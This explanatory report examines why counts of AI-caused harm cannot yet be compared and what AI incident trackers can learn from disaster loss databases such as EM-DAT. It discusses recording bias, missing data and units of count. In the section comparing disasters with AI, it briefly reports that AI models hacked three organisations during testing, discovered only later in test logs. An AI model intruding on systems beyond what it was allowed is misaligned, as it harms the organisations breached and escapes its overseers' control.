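# Standardised accounting of harms from AI systems, with lessons from disaster loss databases

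## What a count of harm measures, and why AI counts cannot yet be compared

Standardised accounting of harms from AI systems means recording deaths, injuries, financial losses and violations of rights under common rules, so that figures can be compared across countries and years. Nobody yet keeps such an account. The few public AI incident trackers are databases, compiled mostly from news reports, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Disaster researchers have worked on a similar problem for about half a century. They keep disaster loss databases, which are structured records of the deaths, injuries, people affected and economic losses from each flood, earthquake, epidemic or other disaster.

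A minister or statistician who opens an AI tracker will probably want to know whether AI is doing more harm this year than last, and whether it is doing more in their country than abroad. A tracker's count alone cannot answer even the first question, because it can rise while harm is falling or stay flat while harm is rising. Several published counts have risen recently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of volunteers' submissions, up from 233 for 2024. In the automated monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the monthly figure peaked at 435 in January 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) cited a project called the Loss of Control Observatory, which had logged more than 300 reports in July, almost double the number in June.

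### Three factors in one number

For an event to enter a tracker, somebody has to use an AI system (or be subject to its use), the use has to do harm, and the harm has to reach the people who keep the record. The number of recorded events, N, is therefore a product:

N = p × E × h

Here E is exposure, the number of people, uses or decisions for which harm was possible. The harm rate, h, is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the recording probability, p, is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) both say that a raw count mixes these three factors together, and the formula only writes this as arithmetic.

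An invented example shows how badly the mixing can mislead. Two countries each make 10 million uses of AI systems in a year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | 10 million uses | 10 million uses |
| Harm rate (h) | 1 per 100,000 uses | 1 per 200,000 uses |
| Harmful events (E × h) | 100 | 50 |
| Recording probability (p) | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded events (N) | 20 | 40 |

Country B has half the harm rate of Country A but four times the probability of recording each harm, so it looks twice as harmful. The example also shows a perverse incentive, because a government that expects others to judge it by N can improve its standing by letting its reporting get worse.

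The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between years. The AI Incident Database grew by about 55% between 2024 and 2025, which is equally consistent with a harm rate that fell, rose or barely changed. If the recording probability stayed constant while use of AI doubled, the harm rate fell by about 22%. If the recording probability stayed constant and use grew by only a quarter, the harm rate rose by about 24%. If use did not grow but journalists and volunteers caught a 50% larger share of events, the harm rate barely changed.

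"More harm" can mean a larger total, E × h, or a higher rate, h. A health ministry planning services needs the total, whereas a regulator who wants to know whether a product is becoming safer needs the rate. The two can move in opposite directions. They do so in an estimate of chatbots' responses to users at risk of self-harm, though that estimate relies on exposure inferred from scattered usage figures.

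If p stayed constant, the trend in recorded events would match the trend in total harm, whatever the size of p. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a version of this when they argue that stable biases cancel out between two periods. But p for AI incidents is unlikely to be stable, and nobody can be sure whether it is rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might price AI risk, describes two opposite pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, and attention tends to grow with use. Meanwhile, as AI systems become routine, each failure becomes less newsworthy and gets less coverage.

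Late entries also make it hard to compare one year with another. In the data on self-driving cars that Abraham and colleagues examined, the average delay before a report was 170 days, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* carries a note that the database's totals for past years keep changing. Last year's total is still growing, and has had one year less to collect late entries than the total for the year before.

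Comparing countries is harder still. Richards, Benn and Zilka, in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), found that the media reports behind the AI Incident Database are almost all in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents to companies' risk disclosures, notes a tilt towards large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled 1,331 incidents involving children from three trackers. It did not code the country of each incident, and it cautions against reading its figures as global.

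### How an event gets lost

The recording probability is the product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: the harm must be detectable; somebody must recognise it as an AI failure; somebody must make a record that survives; the record must reach a person who reports it; the report must reach the database; and the report must fit the database's definition. Even if each filter let through 80% of the events that reached it, only about 26% would pass all six.

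Some real events are much more likely to be recorded than others. A fatal crash involving a driverless car in the United States will almost certainly be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant has the means to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are also hard to record because they seldom produce an event with a date. So p varies between kinds of harm as well as between countries, and a tracker's total can change just because the mix of harms has changed.

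The identity also simplifies by assuming that every entry is genuine and appears only once. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns a week later may become a second incident. The identity also treats all events as equal in size, although one entry in the AI Incident Database may cover a single victim or several hundred.

California's mandatory collision reports provide a rare check on an AI incident tracker. Companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database held between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series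 was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.199. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded Tesla crashes with a human supervising, and a few incidents outside California, only at a later step. Differences in scope probably explain some of the mismatch. Still, the database did not track the monthly changes in the official record, even though journalists follow self-driving cars closely.

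The mileage reports allowed the same researchers to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while incidents per million miles declined. They think this suggests that growth in driving accounts for the volume of incidents, an explanation they could not have examined with the count alone. The decline was small enough to be chance, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

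An analyst who does not know p can still state how much that uncertainty matters. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends doing this with bounds, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. In the invented example, suppose the analyst knew only that each country recorded between 20% and 80% of its harmful events. Country A's 20 entries would then represent 25 to 100 events, and Country B's 40 entries would represent 50 to 200. Country B could have anywhere from half as much harm as Country A to eight times as much.

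### Two vocabularies

Much of the vocabulary for describing what a count of harm measures comes from disaster statistics. *The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* (2026), a draft prepared by the Inter-Agency Expert Group on Disaster-related Statistics for the United Nations Statistical Commission, defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause" death, injury, damage or disruption. A hazardous event is the occurrence of a hazard at a particular place and time, with a magnitude and a duration. A disaster is the serious disruption of a community that results when such an event reaches people and property. For example, a river's tendency to flood is a hazard, and this April's flood is a hazardous event, which is a disaster only if it seriously disrupts a community.

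Three further terms matter in both fields. *Attribution* is the decision that a given event or system caused a harm, wholly or in part. It can be hard even when nobody disputes the event. For example, most people killed by a heatwave die of conditions such as heart disease, and their doctors do not record heat as a cause. A *baseline* is the fixed earlier period or level that analysts compare later figures with. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while the equivalents for AI in healthcare and content moderation are less standardised.

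Exposure is harder to measure for AI than for natural hazards. In the UN draft, it means the people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas, which can be counted using a census and a flood map. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur", and the natural unit may be a conversation, a mile driven or an automated decision. Companies hold most of the data on these units and publish little of it. The UN draft also treats vulnerability (how susceptible people are) and coping capacity as separate components of risk, whereas the harm rate h combines them with the faults of the system.

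The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
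- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same words as an AI incident, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". It classes near misses as hazards. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions as the basis for reporting across countries.

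"Hazard" therefore means different things in the two fields. Suppose a software flaw makes a car misread stop signs, and the car runs one at an empty junction. A disaster statistician would call the flaw the hazard and the drive a hazardous event without losses. In the OECD's scheme, the drive is an AI hazard (OECD). However, in the explanatory notes in Perset and Aranda's paper, "hazards" also refers to elements of a system's design, training and operating context, which is close to the disaster sense.

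Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 AI hazards (OECD) in the OECD monitor. Treating the combined 14,530 as a count of harms would overstate the number of incidents by 58%. The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident includes "near harm", so a near miss can be an incident in that database and an AI hazard (OECD) in the OECD monitor.

### Why disasters are a useful comparison, and where it may fail

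Governments want disaster loss databases to see where losses fall, decide where to spend on protection, and find out whether the spending worked. Gall, Borden and Cutter (2009), in *When Do Losses Count?*, complained that the United States lacked the baseline needed for the last of these. They also sorted the faults of existing loss data into six biases, including uneven coverage over time, between places and between types of hazard. The minister's question about AI has long been asked about disasters too. Cutter (2001), in *Trends in Disaster Losses*, asked whether rising American losses reflected more damaging events, better reporting, poor social choices or some mixture.

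A rising count of disasters can reflect better recording rather than more disasters. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* recounts how UN bodies announced a four- or fivefold rise since the 1970s based on EM-DAT, a global disaster catalogue whose early growth owed much to better recording. The records from 2000 onwards show no clear increase. Work on the UN framework began in 2019, and the text was still a draft in January 2026. The disaster field therefore can't yet offer a finished standard for counting AI harms, but its attempts and their known errors are useful examples.

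Those attempts may not carry over well to AI. Seismometers register earthquakes under empty deserts, and satellites follow storms that never reach land, so researchers can check a loss database against a list of hazardous events that does not depend on anybody reporting damage. For most AI failures, no such list exists outside the companies concerned. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that Anthropic discovered the three intrusions only after reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent cases of this kind only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

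Instruments measure the hazard and not the loss, so the contrast between disasters and AI harms is less sharp. Weather services measure heat, yet EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* states that heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unrecorded and that the catalogue fails to capture deaths from drought. Heat and drought are probably better guides to AI harms than earthquakes are, because the deaths they cause are diffuse and delayed.

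The other large difference is intent. People who use AI for fraud or intrusion choose their victims, hide their tracks and adapt to defences, which storms do not do. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a tracker of cyberattacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, had listed 177 attacks for 2026 by 17 November, against 80 for all of 2025. Its maintainers caution that these figures show "what got noticed and written up". Every input to the identity is poorly known for such attacks. Failed attacks go unreported, successful ones may stay hidden, and only the attackers know how many people they targeted, which is the relevant measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams but had to leave both unclassified. For some widespread abuses, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, they suggest replacing incident reports with prevalence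 surveys, which ask a sample of people whether it has happened to them.

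## EM-DAT, the global disaster catalogue with entry thresholds

EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, lists disasters since 1900 with the deaths, people affected and economic damage in each country. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), a research group at the University of Louvain in Belgium, has run it since 1988. It holds over 27,000 records, according to EM-DAT's *Introduction*. Like most AI incident trackers, it relies on already published sources. It also has numerical entry thresholds and a long public record of criticism, much of it by CRED's own staff, so it is a good case for studying the benefits and limits of fixed rules in counting.

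Natural hazards account for 64% of the entries in EM-DAT (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025). The rest are technological accidents such as train crashes, factory explosions and chemical spills. The catalogue covers only unintended hazards, so it excludes war, violence and terrorism. It would also exclude an AI-assisted cyberattack, however many people the attack harmed.

### From a news report to a published row

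Suppose a river floods in a low-income country, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reports six deaths and "thousands" of people affected. CRED's staff go through a list of preferred sources every day, including UN agencies, humanitarian organisations, research institutes, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the press. On reading the AFP story, the database manager would create an entry that at first only CRED can see. To become public, the entry must meet at least one of the thresholds in EM-DAT's *Protocols*:

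- at least ten people dead or missing;
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless;
- a declaration of emergency or a call for international assistance.

The invented flood killed too few people to meet the deaths threshold, but it affected enough people to qualify. At least two sources must confirm that a threshold is met, so with only one news story, the entry stays private until a second source, such as a Red Cross report, confirms it. Users then see it after the next weekly update. The two-source rule guards against false reports, but it probably also makes EM-DAT less likely to record disasters in places that few outlets cover.

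Each disaster has an eight-digit identifier combining the year and a sequential number, such as 2004-0659, and the public table adds a three-letter country code. EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content Description* gives the example of a flood that hits both Belgium and Germany, for which CRED publishes two rows with the same identifier and different country codes. An analyst can count distinct identifiers to get the number of disasters, or rows to get the number of national impacts. This scheme would suit AI harms well, because one faulty system can hurt people in many countries on the same day.

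Every month the staff search beyond the listed sources, review any disaster that was still going on, and choose which figures to publish. They choose the figure for each column separately, so one row may combine a UN report's figure for people affected with a reinsurer's estimate of damage. They generally prefer figures that cover a wider area and a longer period, and they favour later reports over earlier ones and institutions over the press.

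These preferences are informal, and the database manager can override them. In EM-DAT's own example, a report mentions 200 deaths, while a newspaper quotes regional authorities as saying 243 people are dead or missing. The manager may take the newspaper's figure because its precision suggests it is more reliable. But precision is fairly weak evidence of accuracy, and another manager could reasonably choose the report's figure.

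In January and February, the staff review every disaster of the previous year, look for further sources and correct the figures. They also occasionally review older entries on a single topic, such as one type of disaster in one region. Old entries can therefore change, as they do in AI trackers. Since the end of 2024, CRED has also published archived snapshots so that researchers can cite the exact version they used.

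The public table does not show sources, so outsiders cannot check how CRED chose the figures in any particular row. CRED says it withholds the sources for legal reasons, to protect the services it depends on, and to stay neutral where data are politically sensitive. Delforge and colleagues published totals by source instead. For 2000–2023, twenty sources cover 97% of the entries. AFP, to which CRED pays a subscription, documented 9,366 of them, three times as many as the next source, the reinsurance firm Aon. Users can see from these totals that the catalogue relies heavily on AFP, but they cannot tell which death tolls came from it.

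### Turning words into numbers

Reports of disasters are often vague, and two members of staff might read the same phrase differently. EM-DAT has coding rules to prevent this.

| What the source reports | What CRED enters |
|---|---|
| "Thousands" affected | 2,000 affected |
| "Hundreds" injured | 200 injured |
| A range from a minimum to a maximum | The average of the two |
| 50 damaged houses, developing country | 250 affected (5 per house) |
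| 50 damaged houses, industrialised country | 150 affected (3 per house) |
| 50 destroyed houses, developing country | 250 homeless (5 per house) |

The rules make entries consistent but not necessarily accurate. EM-DAT records "thousands" as 2,000 whether the true number was 2,500 or 9,000, and CRED acknowledges that the figure is probably too low. The household multipliers also affect which disasters reach the entry threshold of 100 people affected. A disaster in a developing country reaches it with 20 damaged houses, whereas one in an industrialised country needs 34.

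CRED converts damage figures into US dollars at the exchange rate of the time and then adjusts them for inflation, using the American consumer price index for every country. If the index stands at 93 for 2019 and 100 for the latest year, damage of $1 million in 2019 becomes about $1,075,000. The adjustment doesn't allow for growth in population or wealth, so it is only the first step in normalisation.

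An AI tracker could copy EM-DAT's coding rules almost unchanged, but not its thresholds. Many AI incidents harm one person, as when someone dies after conversations with a chatbot or police arrest someone after a false facial match. A ten-death threshold would exclude all of these cases. The 100-person threshold would include more incidents, but EM-DAT defines affected people as those who need immediate assistance. Applicants wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring model would not qualify, even if there were thousands of them.

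### Five documented biases

The EM-DAT documentation describes five biases, using labels from Gall and colleagues. *Time bias* is a change in the quality and coverage of reporting over the years. The number of recorded disasters starts to climb in the 1960s. The US government created its Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance in 1964, and CRED followed in 1973 and EM-DAT in 1988. Over the same decades, satellites, personal computers and the web made distant disasters easier to hear about.

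UN bodies announced a fivefold rise in disasters, based on the World Meteorological Organization's count of 711 for 1970–1979 and 3,536 for 2000–2009. Our World in Data sorted EM-DAT's events by death toll and found a steep rise during the 1980s and 1990s in small events, those with fewer than 200 deaths. Disasters that killed thousands were unlikely to go unrecorded even in 1950, so the growth among small events suggests that recording improved. Researchers could run the same check on AI trackers if the trackers graded severity consistently.

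The EM-DAT team strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 from trend analyses, and since September 2023 a "Historic" column has marked those rows. The cut-off reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because CRED's sources have continued to change, as Delforge and colleagues point out. CRED lost a Lloyd's casualty magazine in 2009 and three other regular sources in 2015 and 2016, and in 2019 it began systematically monitoring the European Union's humanitarian aid office. Each change has presumably altered the probability that a disaster is recorded.

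*Threshold bias* means that the catalogue misses more small disasters than large ones. This is partly due to the entry rules, which admit a disaster with fewer than ten deaths only if it meets another criterion. As a result, when Delforge and colleagues added up deaths by size of event, disasters with fewer than ten deaths contributed far less than those with 10 to 19. Events just above the threshold are probably missed too, since they attract little coverage. Local studies have found that small disasters can add up to a large share of losses.

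Heatwaves also illustrate *hazard bias*, the uneven coverage of different types of hazard, and *geographic bias*, the uneven coverage of places. EM-DAT has 275 heatwaves for 2000–2024, of which 32% occurred in Japan, India, Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. Those seven countries hold more than a quarter of the world's population, so the near-absence of sub-Saharan Africa is better evidence of geographic bias. Statisticians usually estimate heat deaths by comparing the deaths in a period with the number expected, and many poor countries have no reliable register of deaths.

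For epidemics, by contrast, the entry threshold is too low. So many outbreaks cause ten deaths or 100 cases that CRED cannot practically monitor them all, and it has always left out pandemics. One threshold does not suit every hazard. AI harms probably vary even more, since 100 wrongful arrests would be an enormous number and 100 scam messages would be trivial.

*Accounting bias* is uneven reporting of different kinds of loss. Deaths are the best covered, while only about 20% of entries since 1900 include economic damage. Insured damage is more likely to appear than uninsured damage because reinsurers publish estimates of it. Only 13% of disasters in Africa between 2000 and 2019 had a figure for economic losses. Death tolls are also uneven, as they tend to include people who died in a flood but miss those who died later of disease.

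CRED also inherits differences between the institutions it relies on, which Gall and colleagues called systemic bias. EM-DAT's *General Issues* gives the example of a heatwave that hits two neighbouring countries. One country's institutions may include deaths from simultaneous wildfires or air pollution while the other's do not, and the two may date the heatwave differently. CRED enters both figures as reported, without using a model to reconcile them, so the two rows look comparable when they are not. AI trackers face the same risk when they take victim numbers from police forces, companies and courts in different countries.

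### Missing figures

Even disasters listed in EM-DAT's public table may have missing data. *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters* (Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf, 2022) examined the 11,124 disasters from natural hazards that EM-DAT recorded for 1990–2020. Between 1.3% and 22.3% of values were missing for human impacts, depending on the variable. Among the economic variables, 41.5% of values were missing for total damage, 88.1% for insured damage and 96.2% for reconstruction costs.

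The 1.3% figure for total deaths is probably easy to misread, because a blank in the public table can mean either that nobody died or that the toll is unknown. When Our World in Data tried to reproduce the result from that table, 30% of the events had no death toll, and it could not tell how many of those were missing data. A separate code for "unknown" would remove the ambiguity, and an AI tracker could adopt one from the start.

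Jones and colleagues then tested whether the gaps were random. They used logistic regression, which estimated how the probability of an empty cell depended on other known facts. Total damage was more likely to be missing for disasters in lower-income countries, for deadlier ones, for those after 2002, and for droughts, epidemics and extreme temperatures. Numbers of dead and affected people, however, had fewer gaps in lower-income countries than in high-income ones. The researchers suggest that people have a reason to report these numbers because international aid depends heavily on them. Completeness may therefore depend on who stands to gain from a figure, and the same could be true of data on AI harms.

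Missing damage figures distort averages when the gaps follow a pattern. Suppose there are ten floods in a year. Five hit high-income countries and cost $100 million each, and all five have damage figures. The other five hit lower-income countries and cost $20 million each, but only one has a figure. The six recorded figures average about $87 million, while the average for all ten floods is $60 million.

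| Treatment of the four blanks | Total damage | Average per flood |
|---|---|---|
| True values | $600 million | $60 million |
| Leave them out | $520 million | $87 million |
| Enter zero | $520 million | $52 million |
| Enter the average of the reported values | $867 million | $87 million |

Missing damage figures also distort trends. Suppose an identical set of floods occurs the next year and every country reports its damage. If an analyst leaves out blanks, the average falls from $87 million to $60 million, while the total rises from $520 million to $600 million. One newspaper could say that floods are becoming less destructive and another that losses are growing, although only the reporting has changed.

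A better method would be to estimate each missing loss from similar disasters in similar countries, which in this example gives the true total. This works only if the unreported floods resembled the reported one. Multiple imputation, one of the methods that Jones and colleagues discuss, fills each gap several times with different plausible values, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty in those values. No test can rule out that the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, for instance because governments conceal their largest losses. The researchers therefore recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions.

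*The untold story of missing data in disaster research* (Jones, Kharb and Tubeuf, 2023) reviewed 433 quantitative studies that used EM-DAT. Only 44.6% acknowledged missing data, and 33.5% tried to deal with it, mostly with improvised methods. Researchers commonly drop every event with a missing value. If a dataset had 15 variables and 9% of its values were missing, spread evenly throughout, this would discard about 76% of the events.

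Specialists still disagree about how to handle missing values. The EM-DAT team urges users to prefer advanced methods such as multiple imputation. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, which compares losses between levels of development, analyses only reported values, on the grounds that no validated method of unbiased imputation exists for disaster impacts. That is a fair objection to careless imputation, but leaving out blanks also requires assuming that disasters with missing values resemble those with reported ones, and the work on 1990–2020 gives good reason to doubt this.

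The results also suggest that the advice to use only data from 2000 onwards is more useful for counting events than for adding up damage. The list of disasters is fuller for those years, but gaps in the loss figures became more likely after 2002.

### The loss of US funding

USAID, the American foreign aid agency, supported EM-DAT from 1999 until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Dunne (2026), in the climate news site Carbon Brief's article *EM-DAT*, reported that USAID had paid 90% of the database's annual budget of about €300,000. EM-DAT's director, Niko Speybroeck, learned by letter in February 2025 that the funding would stop. The budget was small for a database that had more than 92,000 registered users by December 2024.

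CRED has kept the database going. In a start-of-year message to users titled *2025*, Speybroeck (2026) promised continued free access for non-commercial use. He planned to raise money from commercial subscriptions and a premium service, and to set up an advisory board to help find new funders. CRED also paused the annual meeting of its scientific and technical advisers. It intends to create regional data hubs, managed by local organisations, to find missing events.

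In March, four climate scientists published *The World's collective disaster memory must be preserved* (2026), an open letter that more than 4,000 academics and students had signed by late May. Speybroeck told Dunne then that possible funders had sent "positive signals" but there was "nothing on paper yet". CRED issued a new licence agreement on 16 November 2026, and its documentation still describes EM-DAT's future as dependent on its users and partners. If the funding shortage forces staff to read fewer sources, the number of recorded disasters could fall even if just as many occur, which would add another time bias to the catalogue.

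### Whether the data can support a trend

The open letter argues that EM-DAT's consistent criteria help separate improvements in reporting from real changes in hazards, exposure or vulnerability. Critics doubt that the criteria are consistent enough. Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, an essay on a disaster research website, objects that the thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 people affected are arbitrary, and that 11 and 99 would have done as well. In its example, lightning kills nine people in a village of 90 that has no power to declare an emergency. The village copes with help from nearby, so the disaster never enters the catalogue.

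Radix's objection to the third threshold matters more for trends. Declarations of emergency and appeals for help are political decisions, which leaders may avoid for fear of looking incompetent or make to seem decisive. The legal power to make them has also changed greatly since 1900, and aid from a colonial power to its colony became "international" only at independence. Whether a flood qualifies could therefore depend on the decade in which it happened. Radix values EM-DAT and opposes shutting it down, but considers the data inadequate so far to show how disaster numbers are changing.

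CRED's staff accept much of this. As early as 2004 they warned that their graph of rising disasters really showed "the evolution of the registration of natural disaster events over time". They reply that users can handle a bias once it is documented. Delforge and colleagues suggest leaving out the years before 2000 or events with few deaths, concentrating on one region, and checking whether a result survives small changes to the data. Speybroeck, Noy and colleagues (2026), in *The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved*, add that known faults are a reason to invest in a database, because continuous work improves it.

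The reply is convincing for some uses. An analyst who studies only disasters with many deaths since 2000 avoids most of the growth in small events. The analyst can also partly account for the political threshold, because the public table shows whether a country declared an emergency or appealed for help. Removing the rows that qualify on those grounds alone would show whether the trend changes. This is a good reason for both disaster catalogues and AI trackers to record which criteria each event met.

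Documentation helps much less with events that nobody recorded. Users who know that sub-Saharan heatwaves are missing still can't tell how many there were, and they can't recover them by filtering the existing rows. EM-DAT's counts alone therefore can't support a claim about the long-term global number of disasters, though they can support narrower comparisons where coverage has been fairly steady. AI trackers do not yet have a period of steady coverage.

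## The AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

AI trackers lack a period of steady coverage partly because they are young and partly because the people who run them keep changing how they find and label events. At the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the two best-known trackers, human editors turn articles sent in by volunteers into records. The other, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), uses software for almost all of this work. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the harm in each AIID incident and collects no events of its own.

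### From a submitted article to an AIID incident

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, which transcribes medical appointments, had put a false claim of drug use into a patient's record. The article is now a source for incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database.

AIID's editors follow rules laid down by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An editor first enters the article as a *report*, with its title, author, date, web address and full text. The editor then decides whether it describes an *incident*, using five questions:

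- Was there a specific event?
- Was an AI system identifiably involved?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Did the event do harm, or come credibly close to doing so?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The answer is clearly no in the scribe case, but other cases are harder. Incident 1691 is a knife attack on three children in Zürich in 2024, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. An editor working from press reports can't know whether he would have attacked them anyway. AIID can still include such cases because it records documented allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

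If the event already has a record, the editor adds the article to it as another report. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident record with a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names or types of the developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved. Later lawsuits, recalls and apologies normally go under the original incident.

The AI Incident Database classifies articles that describe a danger but no event as *issues*, which roughly correspond to what the OECD calls AI hazards. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained that two years of such submissions had piled up in the review queue because the definition of an incident was "eventy". A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is an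 incident, but one that detects the same fault and shuts itself down usually isn't.

Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in mid-2026, about twice the 750 or so that its editors had reported in 2024. The incidents came from 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run keyword searches. By late September 2026 the newest incident was number 1697, but the database holds fewer incidents than that because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

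### From a news feed to an AIM record

AIM starts with Event Registry, a commercial news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day involve AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, they go through these steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant.
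2. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, AI hazards (OECD) and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It uses three articles from different outlets, favouring outlets that rank highly in their own countries.
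5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new record.

AIM's 9,218 incidents in mid-2026 were about six times AIID's total. AIM's growth rate is less clear, because the OECD's methodology page gives about 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The record month, January 2026, had 435, or 14 a day, much closer to the lower figure.

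### The MIT ratings and the AIAAIC repository

The MIT tracker feeds the reports attached to each AIID incident into a language-model pipeline built by Arcola AI. The model rates the incident on 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, at five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. It also warns that some misclassifications probably remain and that users should treat trends as indicative.

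The main advantage of using a model is coverage, because it can rate every incident and rate them all again when the scale changes. The two main classifications that people had applied to AIID by hand each covered only about 200 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. But a model can't rate an incident that nobody submitted, so any incident missing from AIID is also missing from the MIT figures.

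The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) also accepts submissions from the public. It covers simpler algorithms and automation as well as AI, and records controversies and potential harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository holds more than 2,000 incidents, and uses 1,478 entries in its analysis. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that "becomes public". Read strictly, this definition excludes slow or secret harms, which AIID and AIM only tend to miss.

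### One faulty model, thousands of victims

Sidhu and colleagues list the unit of count among the field's unsolved problems. It is unclear whether to count one incident or many when one model's failure harms many people or the same failure recurs in many places, and the trackers' rules differ on this.

Suppose a benefits agency, relying on a faulty model, wrongly accuses 5,000 families of fraud over three years. A local newspaper reports one family's case in March. A national newspaper uncovers hundreds more in June, the families sue in September, and a parliamentary committee publishes its findings in December.

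| Tracker or measure | Likely count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1 | All four articles concern one traceable episode |
| AIID, if the first family gets its own record | 2 | Editors may record both an episode and a notable case within it |
| AIM, if the similarity check works | 1 | The model groups each new story with the first |
| AIM, if the check fails every time | 4 | Each burst of coverage becomes a new incident |
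| MIT tracker | 1 | It has one entry per AIID incident, rated on several kinds of harm |
| Families harmed | 5,000 | No tracker's count shows this |

AIID treated the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a real case of this kind, as one incident. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording the scandal as one incident and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. They also could not establish when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, so the incident's date is uncertain.

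Other AIID records cover a single victim. Incident 1696, for example, concerns a man in Florida who allegedly made sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour. It and the Dutch scandal each count as one incident. The database also groups similar harms inconsistently. Many car crashes involving driver-assistance software have their own entries, but one entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

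AIID's editors introduced *variants* to deal with repetition. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can create a full incident instead if treating the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different location or institution. This suggests that variants don't add to the incident count, which therefore depends partly on the editors' judgement of what is important.

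For influence campaigns and other coordinated operations, the guide allows one incident for the campaign and another for a notable event within it. Editors link the two records and aren't supposed to create a separate record for every post or victim. This is sensible for an archive, because a reader may want to find either the campaign or the event, but statistics based on these records count the same harm twice.

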